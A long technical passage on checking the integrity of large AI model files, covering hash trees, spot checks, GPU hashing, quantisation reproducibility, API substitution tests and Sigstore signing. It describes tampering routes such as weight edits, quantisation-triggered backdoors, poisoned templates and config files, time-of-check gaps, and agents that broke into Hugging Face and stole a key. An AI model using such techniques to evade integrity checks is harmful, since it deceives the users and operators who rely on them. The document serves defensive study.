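The number of steps in the search grows slowly with file size. A 1 TB file has about 238,000 blocks of 4 MiB (just over 4 million bytes), and the tree above them has 18 levels. If one holder sends two 32-byte digests to the other at each level, they find the altered block after exchanging just over a kilobyte. The whole tree takes up about 15 MB. When many blocks differ, sending all the block digests at once is simpler and takes about 7.6 MB.

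The LOCKSS designs locate damage less precisely. The system that libraries were testing in 2003 searched for damage by calling further polls, each on a smaller part of the journal. With that year's redesigned vote, a mismatch in the final round would narrow the search in a 1 TB file only to about 450 GB. The running hash in the 2005 vote finds the first altered block, but the poller must repair that block before finding any others.

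The machines in the CLOCKSS archive send a separate hash for every web address in a journal, which identifies all the damaged files at once. The same method would work for a model published as many files, although each file may still be several gigabytes.

### What a stored tree can't prove

Building the tree requires reading the whole file, so a holder will want to build it once and keep it. The saved tree makes later searches much faster and lets a program check one block at a time. The program hashes the block, combines the result with the 18 neighbouring digests on the way up the tree, and compares the outcome with a root it trusts. Someone who needs only part of a model can therefore check that part without reading the rest.

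But a saved tree has the same weakness as a saved digest. Two holders who compare saved trees will miss any block that an intruder altered after the trees were built, and a holder could delete the terabyte file, keep the 15 MB tree, and answer every question about the digests correctly.

The nonce has to go into the hash of every block. If it is only hashed with the root, anyone who has saved the root can compute the answer without reading the file. With the nonce in every block, the holder must read the whole file and build a new tree for each challenge, so the check takes as long as any other full hash. A tree is still a better vote than a single digest, because a poller that loses can see immediately which blocks to replace.

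### Checking a random sample of blocks

A spot check saves time by reading only part of the file. The poller sends a nonce and a list of randomly chosen block numbers. The voter hashes the nonce followed by those blocks. The poller does the same with its own copy and compares the results. The voter must not be able to predict the list, or it could keep only the listed blocks.

Let f be the share of blocks that differ between the two copies and c the number of blocks in the sample. Each sampled block matches with probability 1 − f, so all of them match with probability (1 − f)^c. The chance of finding at least one difference is therefore:

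1 − (1 − f)^c

If 1% of the blocks differ, a sample of 460 finds a difference 99% of the time. The sample size doesn't depend on the size of the file, so 460 blocks are enough for 100 GB or 10 TB. At 4 MiB each, they total 1.9 GB, which each side can read in about two seconds.

Small changes are much harder to find. The table shows the chances of detecting a change in a 1 TB file when a poller compares samples with one voter, and when it compares a different random sample with each of 20 voters.

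| Altered blocks in the poller's copy | One voter, 460 blocks | 20 voters, 9,200 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (4 MiB) | 0.2% | 4% |
| 32 (134 MB) | 6% | 71% |
| 2,384 (1% of the file) | 99% | Over 99.99% |

When only one block differs, the poller's chance of finding it is roughly the share of the file it reads, so it must read half the file to have an even chance. Smaller blocks don't improve these odds for the same amount of reading.

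The chance that a spot check detects a change depends on how many blocks the change touches, not how many parameters it alters, so a change confined to one block is the hardest to find. Each 4 MiB block holds about two million parameters. If someone changed one parameter in every 10,000, spread at random through the file, every block would contain about 200 changed parameters, so checking any one block would expose the change. Replacing the whole model would be just as easy to detect.

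Splitting the work among 20 voters also weakens the vote, because most of the sampled blocks are compared with only one other copy. A mismatch shows that either the poller or that voter has an altered block, but not which one. The poller can find out which with little extra work by asking all 20 voters to hash that one block with fresh nonces and applying the usual agreement threshold.

### Proofs of possession and retrievability

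In a LOCKSS poll, the poller can check an answer because it has its own copy of the file, but someone who has handed a file to a storage company may not have kept a copy. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) introduced a way to run spot checks without one. Before uploading the file, the owner uses a secret key to compute a small tag for each block, and stores the tags with the file. Later the owner names some random blocks, and the company's server combines them with their tags into one short proof. The owner needs only a small, fixed amount of data to check the proof, however large the file is.

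A model publisher could use this method to check that distant mirrors still hold a release, without keeping a terabyte copy online for comparison. The publisher has to compute the tags while the file is still good, so the method can't be used to tell which of two existing versions is the original. Like any spot check, it can also miss small losses. With 460 sampled blocks, a server that has lost one block of a 1 TB file will pass about 99.8% of the time.

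Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, set a stricter goal they call a proof of retrievability, in which the server must show that it retains enough data for the user to recover the entire file. The amount of communication and the number of storage reads stay almost the same as the file grows. Shacham and Waters, in *Compact Proofs of Retrievability*, define security as the ability to extract the user's data from any server that passes the check. They give the first schemes with full proofs of security against arbitrary attackers.

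Sampling alone can't meet that requirement, because it misses small losses. The usual solution is to add an error-correcting code, which is extra data that lets the user rebuild missing blocks. *Robust Remote Data Checking* (Curtmola, Khan and Burns, 2008) combines such codes with spot checks to raise the probability of proving possession as high as the user wants. Suppose the code can rebuild any 1% of a 1 TB file, which takes at least 10 GB of extra data. Sampling 460 blocks will probably expose a loss of more than 1%, and the code can repair any smaller loss.

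This protects people who want the original file back, but it does much less for someone about to run the copy. Software that loads a model reads the weights as they are, without first rebuilding them from the code, so it would use an altered block even though the original was still recoverable.

### When only a full hash will do

Research has shown that very small edits to a model's weights can change how it behaves. Anyone worried about deliberate tampering therefore has to read every block, especially a company about to load a model from a machine that an intruder may have accessed, or a hosting site checking its files after a break-in.

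Spot checks are good enough for other purposes, such as establishing that a mirror still has most of a file, that a disk is failing badly, or that a holder has swapped one model for another. They are also a quick first test, because a mismatch in the first two seconds makes the 17-minute full hash unnecessary.

A full hash takes a long time to run, but it adds little load if it is run only occasionally. Hashing a 1 TB file once every three months averages 11 GB a day, or about 11 seconds of reading. Daily spot checks of 460 blocks read about a sixth as much, but they would take 518 days on average to find one altered block, which the quarterly hash would find within three months.

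The holder can also avoid a long interruption by spreading the full check over the three months, reading a few blocks each day in a secret random order. But an attacker who learned the order could alter blocks just after the holder had read them, so this method cannot replace a complete check immediately before use.

### Sentry

Ordinary hashing is slow because each step needs the result of the previous one. SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, so a 1 TB file takes more than 15 billion steps in sequence. The blocks of a hash tree don't depend on one another, so many processors can work on them at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, have thousands of small processors suited to this.

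*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that hashes a model after it reaches the GPU's memory. This removes the gap between checking the file and using it, during which an intruder could change it. By default, the system divides the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each block in a separate thread. A second program then combines the digests in pairs until only the root of the hash tree remains.

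A model's layers are usually scattered across GPU memory, so Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of hashing them. The first copies all the layers into one block of memory, which needs as much extra memory as the model itself. The second builds a separate tree for each layer, which gives every layer its own digest but is slow for models with many layers. The third uses a lookup table to hash the layers where they are. It was usually the fastest, and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for the largest model.

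The tests covered five models, from a 270 MB image classifier to GPT2-XL, an older 8.6 GB language model. The main tests ran on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. A comparison test hashed the same models on a 64-core processor using the method of Sigstore, a widely used software-signing system.

With the layers left in place, Sentry was between 11 times faster (SHA-256 on GPT-2) and 269 times faster (SHA-3, a newer hash function, on GPT2-XL). SHA-256 gained less because modern processors have special instructions for it. Its speedup never exceeded about 30 times on the RTX A6000, but reached 52 times on GPT2-XL with an A100, a data-centre GPU.

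The comparison favours Sentry because the ordinary hash is sequential and can't use all 64 cores. Part of the speedup therefore comes from the tree rather than the GPU. A tree hash spread over all the cores would have been a harder test, and for SHA-256 it might have come close to some of Sentry's results.

Gan and Ghodsi mainly report speedups, but one of their timings allows a rough estimate of throughput. They say GPT2-XL takes up to 26 seconds to hash on a processor, depending on the function. If the slowest case was SHA-3, a speedup of 269 times would cut that to about a tenth of a second, or roughly 90 GB per second. At that rate, a GPU would need 11 seconds to hash 1 TB, and less than four minutes to compute the 20 hashes for a poll.

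Those last two numbers are extrapolations. The largest model in the tests was less than a hundredth of that size and fitted easily on one GPU. A terabyte file would need at least 21 such GPUs, or one that processed the file in pieces. Reading the file from disk at 5 GB per second would also take 200 seconds, so a full check would probably add little to the time a user already spends loading the model.

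Holders who want to compare root hashes from Sentry have to agree beforehand on the hash function, the block size and the treatment of layers, because the root depends on all three. The root won't match an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the file. Sentry also offers a lattice hash, which adds the block digests together so that a user can update the total quickly when a few blocks change. The hash tree is safer against tampering, because the lattice hash's 64-byte result is short for a hash built by addition, and an attacker can search for many false blocks whose digests add up to the right total.

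Sentry's model digest covers only the weights in a file, so it would probably not have exposed the malicious files on Hugging Face that carried a Windows program after the weights. Detecting that kind of change requires a digest that covers every byte the publisher released.

### The Intel Labs framework

Spoczynski and Melara's *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a similar system from Intel Labs for models of 100 GB and more. They wrote versions of SHA-256 and SHA-384 in SYCL, a programming standard that can run on GPUs from different manufacturers, and tuned them for Intel's own chips. If a model doesn't fit in GPU memory, the software loads one piece at a time, hashes it and frees the memory before loading the next. It then builds a hash tree from the hashes. A GPU with 80 GB of memory would handle a 1 TB file in 13 pieces.

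The paper's performance claims are much less firm than Sentry's. It says the time to check a 100 GB model drops from minutes to seconds, but doesn't specify a GPU, baseline or exact timing. Its figures for ordinary processors are also inconsistent. It says a 100 GB model takes several minutes, but also that 10,000 models averaging 50 GB take 50 to 100 hours, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB.

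Spoczynski and Melara project that a GPU could check terabyte models in seconds, based on memory inside the GPU that can move 3 TB per second. But by their own figures, the connection that brings data into the GPU carries 32 GB per second, so the transfer alone would take about 31 seconds for one terabyte. They also claim a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but the connection would take about 31 milliseconds to supply each gigabyte.

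The framework's strongest security features don't exist yet because they depend on Intel TDX Connect, a planned link between protected virtual machines and GPUs. These features are meant to let the hardware certify that the check ran correctly on an untampered machine.

The sample code in the paper has two weaknesses that anyone adapting it should fix. It hashes the model file, then has PyTorch, the software that runs the model, read the file from disk again. An intruder could change the file between the two reads, which is the kind of gap the framework is meant to close. The code also marks a model as verified as soon as it computes a digest. It then checks signatures only if the user supplies the signers' keys, so without them it never compares the digest with anything.

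### Repairing one block instead of the whole file

In the 2003 LOCKSS design, a repair transfers the entire archival unit. For a 1 TB model, that takes 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. Under the simulation's settings, the poller may try up to three times, transferring up to 3 TB in total. Sending one 4 MiB block takes about a third of a second on the slower connection.

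A hash tree saves even more time on the recount after a repair. If all 20 voters disagreed and each sent only a single digest, the poller has to hash the whole file 20 more times, which takes another 5.6 hours of computation. If they sent the roots of nonce-based trees instead, the poller can keep the 20 trees from the first count, which take up about 300 MB. It then hashes the repaired block once for each nonce and recalculates the 18 digests above it in each tree, which takes less than a second.

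Replacing only the block that differs also gives a dishonest supplier fewer places to tamper with the file. But the poller should save the old block before overwriting it, because those 4 MiB may be the only evidence of whether a disk failed or somebody edited the model.

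## When honest copies of a model differ

Two copies of a model can differ even when nobody has tampered with them and no disk has failed. LOCKSS had a mild version of this problem with personalised journal pages. The differences are larger with models because people split the files differently, convert them to other formats, store the numbers less precisely or train the model further.

Suppose a poller holds a model as one large file, and its 20 voters hold the same model as four smaller files. If they compare whole-file digests under the rule from the LOCKSS simulations, the poller loses by a landslide and replaces a good copy. If 12 voters store the model as the poller does and eight don't, the poll is inconclusive, and someone has to investigate a harmless difference.

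### One set of parameters, several digests

A weight file holds the parameters in tensors, which are named arrays of numbers. A toy model might have two tensors, A, which contains only the digit 1, and B, which contains only the digit 2. The table shows three ways to store them.

| Layout | File contents | SHA-256 digest begins |
|---|---|---|
| One file, A first | 12 | 6b51d431 |
| One file, B first | 21 | 6f4b6612 |
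| Two files | 1 and 2 | 6b86b273 and d4735e3a |

The model is the same in all three rows, but each row has a different digest. If the holders hash each tensor separately, they get 6b86b273 for A and d4735e3a for B in every layout.

Weight files also contain metadata, such as the model's name and settings. Changing one letter of it changes the file's digest but none of the parameters. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports harmless differences of this kind in files for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. One llama.cpp tool can write a file path from the publisher's machine into the metadata. A newer version of another tool produced the same tensors as the older version but different metadata.

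Some changes affect the numbers themselves. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits to make the model smaller. If only multiples of 0.25 are available, 0.30 and 0.37 both become 0.25, so nobody can recover the original numbers from the quantised file or match it to the original's digest. An adapter is a small set of corrections learned in extra training, and merging it into a model changes every tensor it corrects. Full fine-tuning trains the model's own parameters further and can change all of them.

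### Manifests and tensor digests

Holders can avoid many of these disagreements by deciding in advance which files make up a release. A manifest lists those files with their sizes and digests. It works well for people who keep the files exactly as published, but anyone who has split or converted them will fail the check.

Tensor digests allow for more variation. The llama.cpp tool *gguf-hash* hashes each tensor separately because ordinary hashing programs report a mismatch whenever the metadata changes. The version in Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (2026) can also check the results against a manifest. Ecosyste.ms' *GGUF Tools* describes another tool that sorts a file's contents before hashing them so that their order doesn't matter. Holders have to agree on the tool beforehand, as they do with Sentry.

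The manifest should also record each tensor's name, shape and number format. Otherwise an attacker could swap the contents of two tensors without changing the set of digests. Holders who use *gguf-hash* should select its SHA-256 option, because the default, xxh64, is a fast hash suitable for catching accidental damage but not deliberate tampering.

| Difference between two copies | Do the tensor digests match? | What holders can compare |
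|---|---|---|
| Split into different files | Yes | Tensor digests |
| Changed metadata | Yes | Tensor digests, plus the metadata separately |
| Different file format | Only if the converter leaves names, layout and number format alone | Copies in the same format, or a repeated conversion |
| Quantisation | No | Copies of the same quantised file, or a repeated conversion |
| Merged adapter | Not for the tensors it corrects | The original model and the adapter, before merging |
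| Fine-tuning | Usually not | Copies of the same fine-tuned release |

An attacker can change anything a digest leaves out without changing the digest. Tensor digests like Sentry's would probably have missed the malicious Hugging Face files described earlier, because neither the added program nor the edited template changed a tensor.

### A separate poll for each variant

Holders could treat every published variant as its own artifact and poll only other holders of the same variant. This removes the false alarms but leaves fewer voters in each poll. If 60 holders are spread evenly over six variants, each poller has only nine others to ask, one short of the LOCKSS quorum of ten. An attacker would also need far fewer machines to control the poll on an unpopular variant.

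The name of a quantisation format is not enough to identify a variant. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small quantised models could still define words. With Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, accuracy was stable in all files of models with at least a billion parameters, except one publisher's build of Llama-3.2-1B, which lost 5%. Two publishers' files can therefore differ in contents and quality even when the model and format name are the same. A poll has to specify the publisher and the exact release.

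Agreement between copies shows only that they match. Patodiya's *Broken on Arrival* (2026) tested 305 quantised files from the official library of a model registry and found seven that did not work, affecting three of 35 model variants. Six of the seven solved none of 164 test tasks. Everyone who downloaded one of these files would have the same broken copy, so a poll comparing their copies would accept it. A model that produces nonsense has also not necessarily been tampered with.

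### Repeating the conversion

Someone with the original weights can check a quantised file by quantising the original again and comparing the results. To find out how often this is possible, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories that used GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, in August 2026. Two had no weight file. For the other 198, they checked whether an outsider could obtain the original weights, a record of the software version and build environment, and any calibration file, which tells the quantiser which weights matter most so that it can store them more accurately.

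None of the 198 repositories passed. Liu and Tsai acknowledge that this result partly follows from the test's design, because GGUF has no field for the build environment. By their more generous measure, 148 repositories had retrievable weights and calibration data, and the publishers of 19 stated in their documentation which llama.cpp release they had used.

Their attempt to reproduce particular files is more informative. They tried to recreate two quantised files from each of four repositories by one publisher, who had released the full-precision weights and calibration files. Using only the published information, they reproduced one of the eight. Once they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven exactly on an x86 PC and five on an ARM-based Apple computer.

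One missing detail was the publisher's quantization recipe. In some models, the publisher had stored certain tensors at higher precision than the standard Q4_K_M setting does. Liu and Tsai could read these choices from the finished file but not from its name.

The other cause was how the quantiser rounds its arithmetic. For example, a calculator that keeps three digits can give two answers to 1.23 × 1.24 − 1.52. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 1.53 − 1.52 = 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0052. Some processors combine the two operations and round only at the end, and others don't. The quantiser uses this kind of arithmetic to choose a scale for each small block of weights, so a tiny difference in rounding can change the numbers it stores. When Liu and Tsai switched off the combined operation, the output in each of the four formats they tested was identical on both kinds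 of processor. They measured quality in only one model, where the setting made no detectable difference.

The remaining file came from an older release of llama.cpp that compiles differently depending on the builder's processor. None of six setups reproduced more than 170 of the file's 339 tensors. On the Apple computer, two other files failed because the two processors encode all-zero blocks differently, even though the values are equal.

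Recomputing the calibration file didn't work either. Liu and Tsai used the same text as the publisher, but none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, yet the new file changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantised model. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file itself.

All four repositories, and a fifth that Liu and Tsai tested successfully, came from one unusually open publisher. The trial shows that exact reproduction is feasible for recent files when the publisher discloses enough, but not how many of the other repositories would pass.

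A checker that accepts small differences as rounding noise can miss edits that only an exact match would rule out. Liu and Tsai tested this approach by counting weights that moved by more than a tenth of their tensor's standard deviation. By this measure, honest builds differed in up to 0.19% of their weights. A limit of 0.19% would miss about two million small random edits in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Liu and Tsai also made a targeted edit in which no weight moved far enough to be counted, and it changed the model's next word on two of three test prompts.

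Repeating the conversion can't expose a malicious original. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision but misbehave once quantised, and an honest conversion of such a model reproduces the attack exactly.

### Files other than the weights

A model's behaviour also depends on the template that formats each conversation, the configuration files and the code that loads the model. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) left the weights of fifteen models alone and changed only the surrounding code and a settings file. Together, the two files made the software alter each model's answers after the model had produced them. The alterations tested were harmless, such as an added banner.

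In five recent models, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence. It still appeared in 75% to 82% of cases when the signatures covered the weights and software packages but not the two altered files. Arif and colleagues attribute the cases where it did not appear to the way programs format and filter the output. A signature on other files shouldn't affect the output, so the lower figures are poor evidence that partial signing helps. They argue that signing the whole bundle would block the attack, because any change to either file would break the signature. A poll's manifest should likewise cover every file that the software reads or runs.

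The software must also load the same files that the holder checked. In 2026, the security firm Zafran reported flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models. The library is downloaded about seven million times a month. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, it made two requests when fetching a model and checked for unapproved code after the first. If the repository changed before the second request, malicious code could run even though the check had passed.

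Zafran's *FaceHugger vulnerabilities in Hugging Face Diffusers open door to supply chain attacks* attributes the vulnerabilities to a habit of treating downloaded model files as passive data when some of them can run as code. OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) describes a similar gap on the user's own machine, where Diffusers checked the files and later loaded them from a folder that could have changed in the meantime. Hugging Face fixed the reported flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, by moving the check to the point where the code loads. Users can apply the same principle to digests by downloading one fixed revision, checking all of it and loading only that copy from a folder that other programs can't modify.

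### From the file to the running model

A correct file on disk doesn't guarantee that the same model is running. Software may convert the weights to another precision as it loads them, or an intruder may change them in memory. Hashing the weights in GPU memory, as Sentry does, helps the machine's operator detect such changes, but it doesn't help customers who use the model through an API, because they only send text and receive replies and never see the files.

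The model's instructions can change too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that on three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. The company blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. If only the instructions changed, a digest of the weights would not have revealed any of the incidents.

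Customers can test the replies instead. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the replies differ, position by position. A model's replies vary even when nothing is wrong, so the tester checks whether replies differ more between the two sets than within each set.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper test for APIs that report the probability the model assigned to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The test sends the letter "x", asks for one token and records those probabilities. It does this ten times, averages the results and compares them with an earlier set. They tried it on 290 slightly altered versions of five models. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the test ranked the altered one as more suspicious 91.5% of the time,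 compared with 67% for the Gao test. A test based on algebra questions scored 87.8%, close enough to the new test that the difference could be due to chance. But hourly checks for a year would cost $332 with the algebra questions and 14 cents with the new test.

The team then watched 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. No provider confirmed what had happened, and the test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, reported the probabilities the test needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by finding prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. A small change to the model can alter which of the two it outputs, making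 the change visible in the reply itself.

Both methods track changes over time, so they would miss a provider that served the wrong model from the start. Comparing the replies with a reference model can catch this, but an honest provider's replies may also differ from the reference because of its settings. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test that allows for this. They run the advertised model themselves and score how surprising each reply is compared with what the model would normally write. They then adjust the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of an honest provider's settings.

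Replies from another model tend to remain unusual after the adjustment. The test counts replies that score more than three standard deviations above the expected score, and raises an alarm if there are too many. Mei and colleagues set the limit by generating replies under 16 to 19 honest configurations, which gave five to eight unusual replies per 200, depending on the model and type of request.

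Researchers tried the test on 26 services that appeared to be honest. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any of them. A customer who checked the service with the highest rate every week would get three or four false alarms a year. To measure detection, the researchers mixed in replies from cheaper models. When these made up 10% of the total, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. But it almost never detected one version of the previous release when the replies were long, even when that model wrote a quarter of them.

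Two older tests, including the Gao test, caught none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison after Mei and colleagues adjusted them to tolerate the same honest settings. The team adapted these rival methods itself, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The team's own test flagged a provider that openly adds its own instructions to every request, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. An alarm therefore justifies further questions but doesn't prove fraud.

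### Changes that show only on rare inputs

If someone alters a model so that it misbehaves on one request in 10,000, a batch of 200 ordinary requests has only a 2% chance of including one that triggers the misbehavior. Even if it does, a test that allows five strange replies won't flag the model for a single one.

Sending more requests is of limited help because honest copies sometimes give unusual replies too. If one in 100 honest replies counts as unusual, 60,000 requests will produce about 600 unusual replies, with a typical variation of about 24. The six extra replies from the altered model will be hard to distinguish from that variation. If the misbehaviour depends on a secret phrase, ordinary requests may never trigger it.

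Probability tracking has a better chance, because most edits to the weights slightly change the model's response to every prompt, including "x". It works less well on very small edits. Chauvin and colleagues found adapter training much harder to detect than ordinary fine-tuning. In the model they measured, one step of adapter training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of fine-tuning. Liu and Tsai's targeted edit changed only the numbers for a single token, so a test that checks the most likely replies to one letter would probably miss it.

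If a provider cooperates, a checker can also fix the random seed, which determines the model's random choices. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that this makes the output nearly predictable, which makes it much harder for a different model to pass unnoticed. But this check still tests only the requests that someone sends.

### Looking for tampering without a reference

A fine-tuned model may have no trusted earlier copy. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP: Identifying Weight Surgery Attacks in Siamese Networks*, studied this problem in face recognition models. An attacker can edit the last layer of one of these models so that it mistakes two particular people for each other or fails to recognise someone. The edit looks like ordinary fine-tuning, which also often changes the last layer.

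The method uses the earlier layers, which are still intact, to check the final layer. For each pair of photographs, it compares the final layer's result on whether they show the same person with the result implied by an earlier layer. A large difference suggests tampering. In tests on 1,000 attacked models, the method caught more than 95% of the affected pairs and wrongly flagged one normal pair in 1,000.

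At an airport that makes 100,000 comparisons a day, that rate would still produce about 100 false alarms. The method also detects the edit only when the system compares a targeted person's photographs. The paper is an early draft covering one attack on one type of model, and its results don't carry over to language models. An attacker who also altered the earlier layers could remove the disagreement the method relies on.

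## Signatures, public logs and independent rebuilds

A publisher can give everyone a trusted reference by signing its release. Anyone can check the signature without help from other holders, however many copies have been altered. If an attacker replaced a model on every mirror, one person could still detect the change, while a LOCKSS poll would accept the false version.

The signature check depends on the publisher to sign good files and keep the private key secret, and on the user to obtain the right public key and run it.

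### How model signing works

Sigstore is a free public service for signing software. Its model-signing tool uses a format that Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present as a common standard for models of any type or size. With Sigstore's default method, signing takes six steps:

1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and writes a manifest that lists each file's path and digest.
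2. The publisher logs in to an existing account, such as one with GitHub, to prove its identity. An automated training system can use an identity of its own.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that identity. The certificate expires soon afterwards.
4. The tool signs the manifest with the matching private key, then discards the key.
5. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log, and returns a proof that the entry is there.
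6. The tool packs the manifest, signature, certificate and proof into one small file, which the publisher posts beside the model.

To verify a download, the user names the identity that should have signed it. The tool hashes the files again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small language model from IBM. Verification succeeded at first but failed after the tester deleted a configuration file.

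A user checking a signature needs to specify whose it should be, because anyone with a suitable account can produce a valid one. The people who uploaded fake versions of Qwen2 to Hugging Face could have signed them all, and a user who checked only for a valid signature would have accepted them.

One signature covers the whole manifest, which stops an attacker from combining files from two genuine releases. Publishers can also sign in the same format with their own long-term keys or company certificates, but then the file needs no log entry.

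### Stolen keys and compromised signers

Maniatis and colleagues ruled out private keys for LOCKSS because they expected any long-lived secret to leak. Sigstore's short-lived certificates partly address this problem, since a publisher has no permanent signing key that could leak. But an attacker who takes over the publisher's account, or the training system that requests certificates, can still sign files as the publisher.

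The hosting site's keys may matter even more. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) recommends that model hubs vouch for uploaders' identities so that the hubs can sign models automatically at upload. Sigstore would then accept identity tokens from the hub. In July 2026, the agents that broke into Hugging Face stole a key that let them issue themselves valid tokens. At a hub that followed the OpenSSF design, someone who stole an equivalent key might be able to sign models as any uploader.

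A signature doesn't reveal changes made to a model before the publisher signed it. Google (2025) claims that signing a model during training and checking it before each use guarantees that users can trust it, provided nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. That is a large assumption, since Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. If the company had signed those models afterwards, the signatures would have been valid.

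Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls only the storage could replace the current release with an older one from the same publisher, perhaps one with a known flaw. The older release's signature would still be valid. The attacker could also substitute a different model signed by the same publisher, or delete the signature and hope that the user's software loads unsigned files. To prevent these attacks, the user's software has to know which model and version to expect, and refuse to start if the signature is missing.

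Users also need a trustworthy way to get the public key. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells them to download the model, the signature and the certificate from NVIDIA's own services. An intruder who controlled all three downloads could replace them with a matching false set, though a user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice. Josefsson (2026) says in *Best practices for signature verifcation* that PGP, the traditional system for signing software, has always had trouble distributing keys, but that its newer rivals have given up on solving the problem.

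### Unsigned models and unchecked signatures

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. IBM signs models in its Granite family through Sigstore, although IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF lists Kaggle, Google's site for datasets and models, among the hubs that have integrated model signing, but describes the work there as an experiment and a prototype.

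Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains how uploaders can sign commits, the recorded changes to a repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 100,000 repositories on the site and found that users signed only about 1,240 of the 2.02 million commits they made to them in 2023. Only 296 of those signatures were valid, and the paper couldn't determine why the rest failed because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys. These figures are three years old and predate the model-signing standard, so the current rate may be higher.

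Making signatures compulsory greatly increases how many files are signed. Maven Central, the main library of Java packages, requires signatures, and publishers there signed 97.1% of files in 2023. On Docker Hub, where signing was optional, the rate was 1.0%. However, only 72.9% of Maven Central's signatures were valid. Problems with public keys, mostly expired or missing ones, caused over 99% of the failures. Users who see that many harmless failures will be tempted to ignore one caused by tampering.

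Most people who serve models to others still have to arrange signature checks themselves. Kliukovkin reports that NVIDIA and others sign models but that enforcement at download remains manual. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's own software for running models automatically checks for corrupted downloads but leaves signature verification to the user.

Speed is a poor reason to skip checking a file's hash. Kliukovkin tested a 140 GB download on a cloud machine. Hashing the file as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the 37-minute download. Hashing it afterwards added 20 minutes because the machine had to read the whole file from disk again. The download ran at only about 63 MB per second, which left the processor plenty of time to hash. On a link that delivered 5 GB per second, an ordinary sequential hash would be slower than the download.

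Kliukovkin has proposed building this check into KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of machines. In strict mode, KServe would refuse to start a model if any part of the check failed. The proposal was still under review in July 2026. KServe would check the files only once, before the model first starts. Another program with access to the same storage could change them later, and the model server could then restart and load the changed files without a new check.

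### What a public log adds

Suppose a laboratory releases ten models a year and someone steals its credentials to sign an eleventh. Users who check only the signature will accept the false model. But if they also require an entry in a public log, the thief has to record the signature where the laboratory can find it.

Even with a public log, a rogue insider can release a model signed as the company. The log helps the company discover the release, provided someone there regularly looks for entries under the company's name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* overstates this protection when it says that logging means a rogue insider "cannot release new models as if they are signed by the company".

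A log also has to keep its old entries. Most transparency logs store their entries in a hash tree, and the operator signs the root each time the tree grows. Two short proofs let outsiders check the operator's work.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. In a log of eight entries, the proof for entry 3 consists of the digest of entry 4, the combined digest of entries 1 and 2, and the combined digest of entries 5 to 8. The user hashes entry 3, combines the result with these three digests in turn, and compares the final digest with the signed root. In a log of a billion entries, the proof needs only 30 digests, just under a kilobyte.

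A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log still contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose a user saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The operator sends the combined digest of entries 5 to 8. If the user hashes the saved root together with that digest and gets the new root, the first four entries have not changed. If the operator had altered or removed one of them, it could not feasibly find a digest that passes this check.

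### Split views, gossip and witnesses

A dishonest operator can get around both proofs by showing different people different logs, which is called a split view. Only the intended victim sees the log that contains the false model's entry. Everyone else, including the laboratory whose name is on the false model, sees a second log without it. Each log is consistent with itself, so every proof succeeds.

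Users can detect a log operator who shows them different versions of the log by comparing roots, a practice known as gossip. This resembles comparing replicas, but each person sends a 32-byte root instead of hashing a terabyte file. Gossip doesn't need a majority. If two users hold different roots for the same number of entries, and the operator signed both, the signatures prove that the operator cheated. A malicious user can't raise a false alarm by inventing a root, because it would lack the operator's signature. LOCKSS votes carry no lasting signatures, so they can't provide this kind of proof.

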